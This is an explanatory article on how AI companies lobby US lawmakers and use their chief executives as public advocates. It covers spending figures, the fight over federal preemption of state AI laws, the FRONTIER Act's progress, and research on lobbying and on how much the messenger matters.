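# AI industry lobbying and the use of chief executives as its public voices

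## What are AI companies trying to get from lawmakers, and by what means?

AI industry lobbying is the effort by companies that build, supply or finance artificial intelligence to influence what lawmakers and officials decide about it. The companies lobby in person and through paid representatives, as oil and drug companies have done for decades. AI differs a little because few binding rules exist yet, so the companies are arguing over the first ones. They also leave much of the arguing to executive spokespersons, who are chief executives, founders or presidents presenting an industry's policy case to the public or directly to heads of government. Members of the current US Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group.

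### The companies and their opponents

OpenAI, led by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021 and led by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models. Google makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes the Grok chatbot. All five are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable AI models.

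Microsoft was OpenAI's main early backer and sells AI through its office software and the computing power it rents out. Nvidia, under Jensen Huang, is the leading designer of AI chips. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm with large investments in AI start-ups. Many technology companies also lobby through trade associations, which represent companies across an industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is one of the busiest on AI.

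The organisations on the other side are much smaller. Public Citizen and Public Knowledge are consumer advocacy groups that have long worked on technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president is the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, and the Alliance for Secure AI focus on the dangers of AI.

### What they are fighting over

Safety rules affect AI companies' products most directly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills now before Congress that would each give the government power to block a dangerous model. Milder provisions cover audits, in which an outside body checks a developer's safety practices, and incident reporting, a duty to tell the government when something goes badly wrong. One of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third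 parties. Companies have reason to fear liability more than audits, because they can budget for an audit but can't predict the cost of a run of lawsuits.

The AI industry has focused its political spending most narrowly on state law. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the goal of this spending in the 2026 elections as one national framework in place of a patchwork of state laws. The legal tool is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Floor preemption sets a national minimum and leaves stricter state laws standing. A moratorium is a much harsher form that bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period, and Congress can impose one without writing any federal rule to fill the gap.

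The industry argues that fifty sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Carson responds that state lawmakers have stepped in on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. Preemption also faces resistance from the right. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman from Texas, called it a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Many people on both sides would accept a good uniform rule, but they disagree about whether Congress would ever write one and what should happen in the meantime.

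The other stakes vary more from company to company. Nvidia cares most about export controls, the licensing rules on which chips it may sell abroad, above all to China. Companies building data centres need land, electricity and local consent, and opposition to them has spread in both parties. In September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

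Copyright matters to AI companies because they train models on books, journalism and images that other people own. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each urged the White House to protect such training under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Federal agencies also buy from AI companies, so a contracting decision can help or hurt a company as much as a statute can. Rivals that agree to slow down AI development risk breaking competition law, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes an attempt to create an exemption.

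The companies want different things. Huang spent months lobbying for permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips in China, and the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Amodei has publicly argued for tighter chip controls. In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for greater government oversight of AI safety, and President Trump led the opposition (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Yet Brockman, Altman's colleague at OpenAI, helps to fund an election group that tries to defeat lawmakers who push for tougher rules. He gave the money as an individual, so OpenAI can truthfully say it was not the company's.

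Anthropic, one of the three companies whose lobbying POGO added together, has spent years asking for some of the rules that others resist. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, therefore overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money" is on the side of no regulation. The companies' requests for regulation raise a different worry, regulatory capture, in which a regulator or a law comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. For example, a large developer can afford an audit that would put a small one out of business.

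### Channels of influence

Inside lobbying is private contact with officials, while outside lobbying tries to influence them through the public, using advertising, interviews, open letters and campaigns. Companies usually do both at once. For example, on 29 September 2026 Brockman signed an accord with Trump at the White House, and on the same day Altman went on CNBC to explain how carefully OpenAI was pacing its work.

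Registered lobbyists do the routine work of meeting legislators' staff, explaining how a clause would affect their client, and tracking which bills are moving. US organisations that lobby the federal government must file quarterly reports disclosing their spending and the subjects they lobbied on. POGO calculated from these reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026. Companies don't have to report which side of a bill they took, so the spending figures give little idea of what they lobbied for.

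Some direct contact with lawmakers' offices looks less like lobbying. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a dozen congressional aides travelled to Austin, Texas, at industry expense and met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. The group included aides to co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force.

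Trade associations let competitors lobby together and take positions that a well-known company might prefer not to endorse publicly. They also publish economic estimates to support their case. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the economist attributes to faster AI adoption, and the adoption figures are CCIA's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Associations lobby in individual states as well. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill at a committee hearing and then asked the governor to veto it, but the governor signed it.

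Supplying draft bill text is probably the least visible lobbying channel. Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, but anyone may write one, and companies, associations and advocacy groups give congressional staff complete drafts or replacement wording for a single clause. Sponsors invite such proposals by publishing a discussion draft, an unofficial version for comment. A phrase or two in a preemption clause can determine whether a dozen state laws survive.

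Executives reach people whom lobbyists rarely see. At the White House lunch on 29 September, Huang sat to Trump's right and Musk to his left, according to a seating chart Trump posted, which is described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Executives also testify before congressional committees in public, where lawmakers choose the questions. Hearings can quickly turn hostile. In the first week of December, members of both parties attacked Huang at House and Senate hearings over Nvidia chips that may have reached China.

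The industry and its critics both run advertisements aimed at legislators' voters. The week Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft AI bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation was running advertisements in her state that urged her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

Election spending aims to influence who becomes a lawmaker. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The largest in AI is Leading the Future, whose donors include Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Super PACs must name their donors, but dark money groups can spend on politics without doing so, and watchdogs have complained of such money in the AI campaigns. Anthropic, by contrast, restricted its own contribution to policy education, Stan notes.

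### One bill's path through Congress

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft's central bargain. Large frontier developers would have to publish their safety plans and face fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years.

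Inside lobbying has its best chance to influence a bill before a draft is published. According to Shaw's headline, the aides on the Austin trip were drafting the federal bill. That proves contact, but not that any company's wording went into the bill. The outside campaigns became public once the draft was published. Public Citizen, in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". Carson called preemption a "generational mistake".

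Seven weeks of comment followed. Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, worked with the sponsors on its objections and then endorsed the new version, according to Lori Trahan's office in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Her office has an interest in presenting the sponsors as responsive, but the text did change. The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July narrowed the draft's general ban on state regulation of AI development to a ban on new obligations for developers in three areas of catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting.

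According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the duties grow with the developer's size. A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of recent AI spending would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a licensed private assessor with access to its unredacted records. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident, would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could order the model suspended. The same section makes this order the only means by which any federal body could restrict a frontier model on such grounds, a limit on government that would matter to developers.

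The critics also lost a time limit in the rewrite. The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that the July version had no expiry date and would block state laws at once, while the private assessors might take years to set up. Obernolte's office promoted the bill in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations", using the industry's own term for the problem.

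A bill next goes to committee. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and science committees, and LegiScan's record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists no later step as of September. Committees hold hearings, where executives testify, and then editing sessions, to which lobbyists bring amendments. Most bills stop there or soon after. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

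Because floor time is scarce, lobbyists often try to attach a clause to a bill that Congress has to pass. In late 2025, a coalition of technology companies tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, replied that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). If the FRONTIER Act had reached a vote, advertising and the prospect of election money would have put pressure on individual members, and direct access to the president would have mattered when he decided whether to sign it.

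On 19 November, sixteen days after the election, Trahan published a revised outline that replaced the preemption clause with floor preemption, so that more protective state laws would survive. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. The timing suggests that the election prompted the change, but advocacy groups had been pressing for it since June, and it is hard to separate the two influences.

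### The position in December 2026

Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law. The three serious bills pending are the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, and none of them would preempt stronger state laws. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

States have kept passing AI laws. California, New York and Illinois all have safety laws for frontier developers, and Connecticut added a broad act this year. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

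The closest thing to a general federal rule is the accord of 29 September, which the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed along with Brockman and Musk. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. The White House's SI Force has since set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the Trump administration has told agencies to use instead of artificial intelligence.

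Democrats take control of both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They have promised to investigate AI companies, chip sales and the industry's ties to the White House. Several incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a proposed select panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

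## What do AI companies' lobbyists do, and how much is spent on them?

Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists in 2022, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The three companies spent $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than in the previous quarter, POGO found. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

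### Spending by company

Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown fastest. It reported $150,000 in the second quarter of 2024, $910,000 in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported $460,000, $620,000 and $1.2 million in the same quarters, and its nonprofit arm spent another $150,000 in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Axios (2024) and Axios (2025), and the 2026 figures come from Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

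Meta spends far more than either, but its spending has barely moved. It spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). A year later it spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). It spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla together spent $21.25 million in the second quarter of 2026, almost exactly what they had spent in the first, according to Stan. The recent growth therefore comes mostly from the newcomers.

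The table gives each company's spending for April to June 2026 and the main subjects it reported lobbying on this year. Nvidia's figure comes from Stan, and the rest comes from two Axios articles, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

| Company | April–June 2026 | Main subjects reported in 2026 |
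|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | Online child safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy infrastructure |
| Google | $3.57 million | Online child safety, copyright, chips, AI workforce training |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | AI in education, tax, digital trade, patents, cloud computing, copyright |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, defence procurement |
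| Nvidia | $1.25 million | Changes to export-control rules |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy |

Meta's total is a poor measure of its AI lobbying because a company reports one sum for all its lobbying in a quarter. Nobody outside Meta can separate what it spent on AI transparency from what it spent on child safety. Anthropic and OpenAI lobby on little besides AI, so their totals are easier to interpret.

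Companies also differ in how much they disclose about the subjects they lobby on. In its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, Anthropic named seven in-house lobbyists and 14 bills, including two on export controls and three on AI and jobs. It also listed distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. Its lobbyists contacted both chambers of Congress, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. Anthropic listed defence procurement and acceptable use, which were central to its dispute with the Pentagon, but did not list the Defense Department among the bodies it contacted. On the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), OpenAI described its lobbying on computing for the last quarter of 2025 only as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright".

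The totals also depend on how analysts count. Stan's second-quarter figures for Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI add up to $4.42 million, while POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the same companies and months. POGO probably added the separate reports that outside lobbying firms file about their clients. The fees in those reports are large enough to explain much of the gap. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000 in the first quarter and OpenAI paid them $330,000. Disclosure rules require companies to include such fees in their own totals, so POGO's sum may count some money twice. The 61% growth rate is more reliable than the $7.5 million, provided POGO counted the same way in both years. Google's total also varies by source, with Issue One reporting $5.3 million for its parent company, Alphabet,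 and Axios reporting $3.57 million for Google in the same quarter.

Many organisations besides AI developers spend money on AI lobbying. Lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI-related work in the first quarter of 2026, up 36% in a year, and more than 100 organisations hired lobbyists for the first time, Oprysko reported. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, spent $420,000 in that quarter, up from $123,000 a year earlier. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted 1,448 lobbyists working on AI for software and services companies in 2025, about 30% of all AI lobbyists. Some spending opposes the developers' interests. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government.

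### The daily work

Lobbyists spend a good part of their time finding out what is going on. Joseph Hoefer, whose firm represents Amazon, told Oprysko that many companies want to understand what is coming and avoid being blindsided. Other clients want to sell something. Coretsu, a start-up that makes AI tools for government, paid five lobbying firms $610,000 in the first quarter, more than any other client of outside firms except Microsoft.

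Lobbyists' meetings with officials matter most when a decision is close. In March 2026, after the White House published its framework for AI law, lobbyists began shifting their effort from the White House to Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026). K Street is a Washington street whose name is shorthand for the lobbying trade. Anthropic had to turn back to the executive branch in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it and the company took models offline. Its lobbyists then needed officials' permission to switch the models back on.

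A lobbyist who wants to change a draft bill offers replacement wording and, ideally, the name of another legislator who supports it. Issue One, a critic of Meta, reports that the company tried to add a clause to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry complete immunity from legal claims over child safety and privacy. Companies can also file written comments when an agency proposes a rule. The agency normally publishes these comments, so they are one of the few places where outsiders can read what a company asked for.

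Companies hire former congressional staff to do this work. Jared Powell, one of the seven lobbyists Anthropic named, spent 11 years as chief of staff to the Republican congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. Until January 2025, McMorris Rodgers chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which now has the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic also hired Fierce Government Relations, which assigned it six lobbyists, including a former policy director for the Republican congresswoman Elise Stefanik and a former aide to the Senate's health and education committee, according to Legis1. This year Anthropic added Ballard Partners, a firm with ties to Trump.

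*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) estimates that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator saw their income fall by 24% on average when that senator left office. Their knowledge of policy had not changed, so most of the drop must reflect the loss of their contact in the Senate.

Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five voting members of Congress. That was up from the 307 that Fortune (2026) reported for the first quarter. Many of the 324 work for outside firms with other clients, though, and 31 represented at least two of the six companies, so the count overstates the time they spend on AI.

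### The Austin trip

Lobbyists normally go to congressional aides, but in late May 2026 a dozen aides went to the companies, spending three days in Austin on tours, dinners and briefings. The ITI Institute, a nonprofit, sponsored the trip. Its parent, the Information Technology Industry Council, is a trade association whose members want Congress to override state AI laws. The aides included senior counsels from the House subcommittee that oversees AI, someone from the office of Tom Emmer, the third-ranking House Republican, and the legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, the Democrats who co-chair their party's AI task force, according to Shaw.

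Four days after the aides came home, Obernolte and Trahan published the draft that became the FRONTIER Act. The trade association praised the draft, and its chief executive, Jason Oxman, said he looked forward to working with Congress on "preemptive federal AI legislation".

The timing looks bad, but most of the 269-page draft must have existed before the aides left Washington, since nobody writes that much in four days. The draft would also have required large developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year, when the association's members had been lobbying for voluntary standards. The trip probably mattered more afterwards, because aides who have spent three days with a company's executives know whom to call with a question about a clause. Consumer groups usually can't afford to fly a dozen people to Texas.

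Organisations that employ lobbyists can generally pay for only about a day of a House aide's travel, while other nonprofits can pay for longer trips. That may be why the institute, rather than the trade association, sponsored this trip.

### Donations to the inaugural committee

Companies may not give money to a candidate's campaign, but they may give unlimited amounts to an inaugural committee, which pays for the events around a president's swearing-in. Trump's committee raised about $239 million for January 2025, more than double the record his first committee set in 2017. Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million, as did Altman personally. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jeff Bezos of Amazon sat on the platform behind Trump at the ceremony. Later that year the White House named Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the donors to its new ballroom.

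These gifts are best understood as payments for access, since an inaugural committee passes no laws and the election was already over. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) goes further and calls the fundraising "an open invitation for corporate bribery", largely because of what happened afterward. Trump appointed Zuckerberg and Huang to a White House advisory council on AI, and Issue One says that the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing planned for July 2026.

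It is hard to know how much of this the donations caused. Trump already wanted a strong American AI industry, and he would probably have wanted its leaders around him without the cheques. Donors also lost fights. In April 2025, three months after the inauguration, the administration stopped Nvidia, one of the donors, from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. A million dollars seems to have kept a donor from being conspicuously absent, which is worth something with a president who notices who is missing.

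### What lobbying buys

Hall and Deardorff (2006) argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbying mainly helps lawmakers who already agree with the lobbyist. In their model, a legislator cares about several issues but has a fixed amount of staff time, so an hour spent on one issue is lost to the others. A lobbyist offers free research, draft text and intelligence about other members' votes, all of it useful for only one issue. The legislator can then do more on that issue without doing less on the others, and does so without changing any opinion. The model explains why lobbyists spend so much time with lawmakers who already agree with them, which makes little sense if their job is persuasion.

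Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as a subsidy fits AI well. Few congressional aides can say whether 10²⁶ computing operations is a sensible threshold for a safety rule, and most of the people who can are employed by the companies, so the free help lobbyists offer is unusually valuable. But Hall and Deardorff took legislators' preferences as given, and many members of Congress have no settled view on AI auditing. A lobbyist who reaches them early may influence what they think as well as help them act on it.

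*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) found that the resources of the two sides in a lobbying fight only weakly predicted the outcome, partly because rich and poor groups often joined the same coalition. The study followed 98 issues on which lobbyists were working for four years from 1999 and included interviews with more than 300 people involved. Policy had not changed on more than half of the issues by the end. Those defending the existing policy had the strongest advantage, since a bill can fail at many points.

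Because there is almost no federal AI law, that result is encouraging for AI companies that want Congress to leave safety alone and discouraging for those that want preemption, which requires Congress to act. Preemption failed in the 2025 defence bill and again in last month's revision of the FRONTIER Act, while spending reached record levels. The study predates super PACs, which have existed only since 2010, so it can't show what happens when lobbyists have that kind of election money behind them.

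Companies in trouble hire lobbyists, which may be another reason why spending and success are only loosely related. Anthropic's spending rose fastest while the Pentagon was treating it as a supply-chain risk and the Commerce Department was restricting its models, so simply comparing its spending with its results would make it look as if lobbying had made things worse.

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) examined whether clients pay lobbyists for expertise or for contacts. It used lobbyists' campaign donations to identify the politicians they were connected to. When those politicians changed committees, the lobbyists tended to follow them to the new subject, whereas a pure expert on health care, for example, would have stayed with health care. The paper also found a group of specialists to whom politicians of both parties listened, but contacts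 brought in extra money more consistently than expertise did.

If that holds for AI, the companies will hire Democrats' former aides this winter, because their Republican contacts will lose committee chairs in January. But expertise is probably worth more in AI than in most fields, and the study covers only registered lobbyists. Many of the people who explain AI to Congress are engineers and researchers who never register.

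The best evidence that donations buy access is an experiment. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a liberal campaign group that was asking 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom were donors. The researchers decided at random which offices were told that the visitors were "local campaign donors" and which were told only that they were "local constituents". The member of Congress or chief of staff made time for the visitors in 2.4% of the offices told they were constituents and 12.5% of those told they were donors. Counting other senior staff as well, the figures were 5.5% and 18.8%.

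Because the experiment used random assignment, it shows more clearly than any of the other studies that the word "donor" caused the difference. However, the numbers are small, and the 12.5% represents about eight meetings. The experiment also measured only who got a meeting, not what the member did afterwards. Within the AI industry, its findings are most relevant to start-ups and lesser-known investors. Huang and Altman could meet almost any member of Congress without donating, so a donation from them must buy something else, perhaps goodwill, or perhaps very little.

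### How small the sums are

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or about $7.7 million an hour. Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI together spent $7.5 million on lobbying in a quarter, slightly less than Anthropic's revenue for one hour.

Election spending is much larger than lobbying spending. AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups for the 2026 midterms by late September, according to Campaign Legal Center. Spread evenly over the eight quarters of an election cycle, that is $22.5 million a quarter, three times the lobbying figure. The ratio is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different groups (the $180 million includes donations from the founders of Andreessen Horowitz) and because federal lobbying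 filings leave out state lobbying, most advertising and much else.

Even so, these companies could easily afford to spend ten times as much on lobbying. Political scientists have long asked why companies don't spend more on politics. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) pointed out that if donations bought policy at these prices, companies would give far more. One explanation for lobbying follows from Hall and Deardorff's work. The attention of a few dozen aides and members of Congress is scarce, so a company that already has seven good lobbyists may gain little from having seventy.

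Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated how lobbying affected the chances of energy proposals in the 2007–08 Congress and found a real but very small effect. The average return was still above 130%, because the policies were worth so much to the companies. Similarly, Anthropic would lose about $185 million in revenue from a day without sales, so the $1.97 million it spent on lobbying in the second quarter would pay for itself, in revenue terms, if it cut the chance of one such day by about one percentage point. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to detect an effect that small in the record of which bills passed.

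## Why put a chief executive in front of the public?

A famous chief executive can explain a clause to a congressional aide, as a registered lobbyist does, and can also appear on the evening news, which lobbyists hardly ever do. The executive also does this without charging a fee. Companies used their chief executives this way long before AI. Lee Iacocca, who ran the car maker Chrysler, asked Congress in person for loan guarantees in 1979 and then became the face of the company's television advertisements.

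### What a famous executive adds

Journalists report what a famous person says because of who said it. A trade association usually has to buy an advertisement to get the same statement into a newspaper, and readers can see that somebody paid for it. Coverage also affects what people think an issue is about. In March 2015 Tim Cook, the chief executive of Apple, wrote in the Washington Post against Indiana's new religious freedom law, and many people who might have thought the law was about worship began to see it as being about discrimination against gay customers. In *The CEO as Activist*, published in strategy+business, Aaron Chatterji of Duke University argues that chief executives can frame a debate this way, perhaps as well as prominent politicians can.

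Executives can also speak directly to heads of government, as several did over lunch at the White House in September. The president gets something too, such as a photograph or an announcement about a new factory. The staff who would normally check a claim may not be in the room when the executive makes it.

A chief executive's technical authority is hard to judge. The head of an AI company sees test results for models that nobody outside the company has used, so officials have good reason to listen. But knowing how a model behaves doesn't make an executive an expert on liability law or unemployment, and listeners don't always notice when the executive moves from talking about models to talking about those subjects.

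Finally, a chief executive can commit the company, whereas lobbyists have to take an offer back to the client. During the Indiana dispute, Bill Oesterle, who ran the reviews company Angie's List, suspended a $40 million expansion in Indianapolis, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce cancelled staff travel to the state. The governor signed an amendment a week after signing the law, and these decisions may have influenced him more than anything Cook wrote. The White House accord of September 2026 also needed signatures from people who could bind their companies. That power has limits, since a board can remove its chief executive, as OpenAI's board did to Sam Altman for five days in November 2023.

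### What it costs

A company can replace an embarrassing lobbyist within a day, but it can't easily replace a founder whose name the public knows better than the product's. *Policymaker Responses to CEO Activism* lists the business costs that earlier studies found when chief executives took political stands, including sales lost to boycotts and lower employee productivity. Studies also found gains, such as greater commitment from employees who shared the executive's politics. Investors' interest rose in some studies and fell in others.

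Personal scandals damage arguments that have nothing to do with them. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* reports two experiments in which participants read scientists' claims and then attacks on the claims or the scientists. Accusing a scientist of past misconduct or a conflict of interest hurt a claim as much as attacking the evidence for it. The second experiment found the same result with a sample much closer to the US population. Every AI executive has a conflict of interest when talking about AI law, so opponents can always make that accusation.

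The effect of clumsy remarks is less predictable. *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness* (Aronson, 1966) found that a blunder made a highly able person more likeable and a mediocre person less so. That blunder was a spilled cup of coffee, though, and an executive who jokes about job losses has made a worse one. Contradictions probably do more harm than either, because executives give interviews for years and a journalist or senator can compare an old answer with a new lobbying position.

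These drawbacks extend to other companies because most people can name only two or three AI executives. Legislators may base their view of the whole industry on those few people, which can affect smaller companies whose staff have never met them.

### Does it matter who delivers the message?

Chatterji and Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School used Cook's intervention for an early experiment. In an article on the Corporate Sustainability site, they describe asking nearly 3,400 people across the United States whether they supported the Indiana law. About half of those who were asked only that question were in favour, according to the World Economic Forum's *What happened when Apple CEO Tim Cook stood up for gay rights?* (2016). Others first read that the law might allow discrimination against gay people, a concern attributed to Cook, to Oesterle, to the mayor of Indianapolis or to nobody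 in particular. Support was about 40% among people who had read the concern, and it was about as low when the statement had no name on it as when it had Cook's.

So the argument itself persuaded people, and Cook's name added little. Cook did draw attention to the argument, but the experiment could not measure that effect because the researchers showed the statement to everyone in those groups. Cook's stand also increased people's interest in buying Apple products. Chatterji told WRAL TechWire that this kind of activism might do more to rally supporters than to change minds.

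*Assessing the Impact of CEO Activism* (Toffel and Chatterji, 2019) defines CEO activism as speaking out on issues not directly related to the company's core business. The Indiana case fits this definition, since Apple had little money at stake in the law. AI executives who talk about AI law, by contrast, are discussing rules that affect their own companies' revenue, and their audience knows this.

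In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans short texts about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. The study did not include executives, but it did test whether the messenger affects views of AI. On a scale from −100 to 100, good news raised people's view of AI's environmental effect by 20.4 points when attributed to a scientist and 20.7 when attributed to a journalist. Bad news lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, a preference between two kinds of fridge.

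An older experiment seems to point the other way. For *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951), Yale students read four short articles on current controversies, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. The researchers varied the source named at the end of each article, so the submarine article was attributed to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The main analysis covered 61 students and 244 readings. The net share of readers who moved towards the author's view was 23.0% after articles from trusted sources and 6.6% after articles from distrusted ones. On submarines alone, it was 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for Pravda. Students learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source, so distrust made them less likely to accept an argument but didn't affect how well they understood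 it.

The choice of messenger seems to matter most when the audience actively distrusts one of the messengers being compared, which would help explain why these results differ. Before the Yale experiment, 93.7% of students rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1.3% rated Pravda so. The gap in trust between scientists and journalists, or between Cook and a mayor, is far smaller. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments, that found a modest average effect. A credible source immediately shifted attitudes by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who heard the credible source ended up more persuaded than about 64% to 66% of those who heard a less credible one.

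Four weeks later the gap at Yale had closed. The trusted sources had lost 10.7 points and the distrusted ones had gained 7.4, leaving them at roughly 12% and 14%. Psychologists call the distrusted sources' delayed gain the sleeper effect. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues ran 16 experiments to find out when it reliably appears, and the conditions are narrow. People have to notice the important arguments, learn only afterwards that they should doubt the source, and then rate its trustworthiness straight away. An AI executive can't count on the public meeting any of these conditions. Hovland and Weiss also expected no sleeper effect where people automatically think of the speaker when they think of the issue, and many people who think about AI regulation will think of Altman or Elon Musk.

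Chaiken (1980) found that people who expected a subject to matter to them responded to the arguments, while people with little involvement were influenced more by how likeable the speaker was. For AI policy, this suggests that an executive's fame has the most influence on voters who pay little attention to the news, and the least on the legislative aides who write audit requirements.

### Speaking against one's own interest

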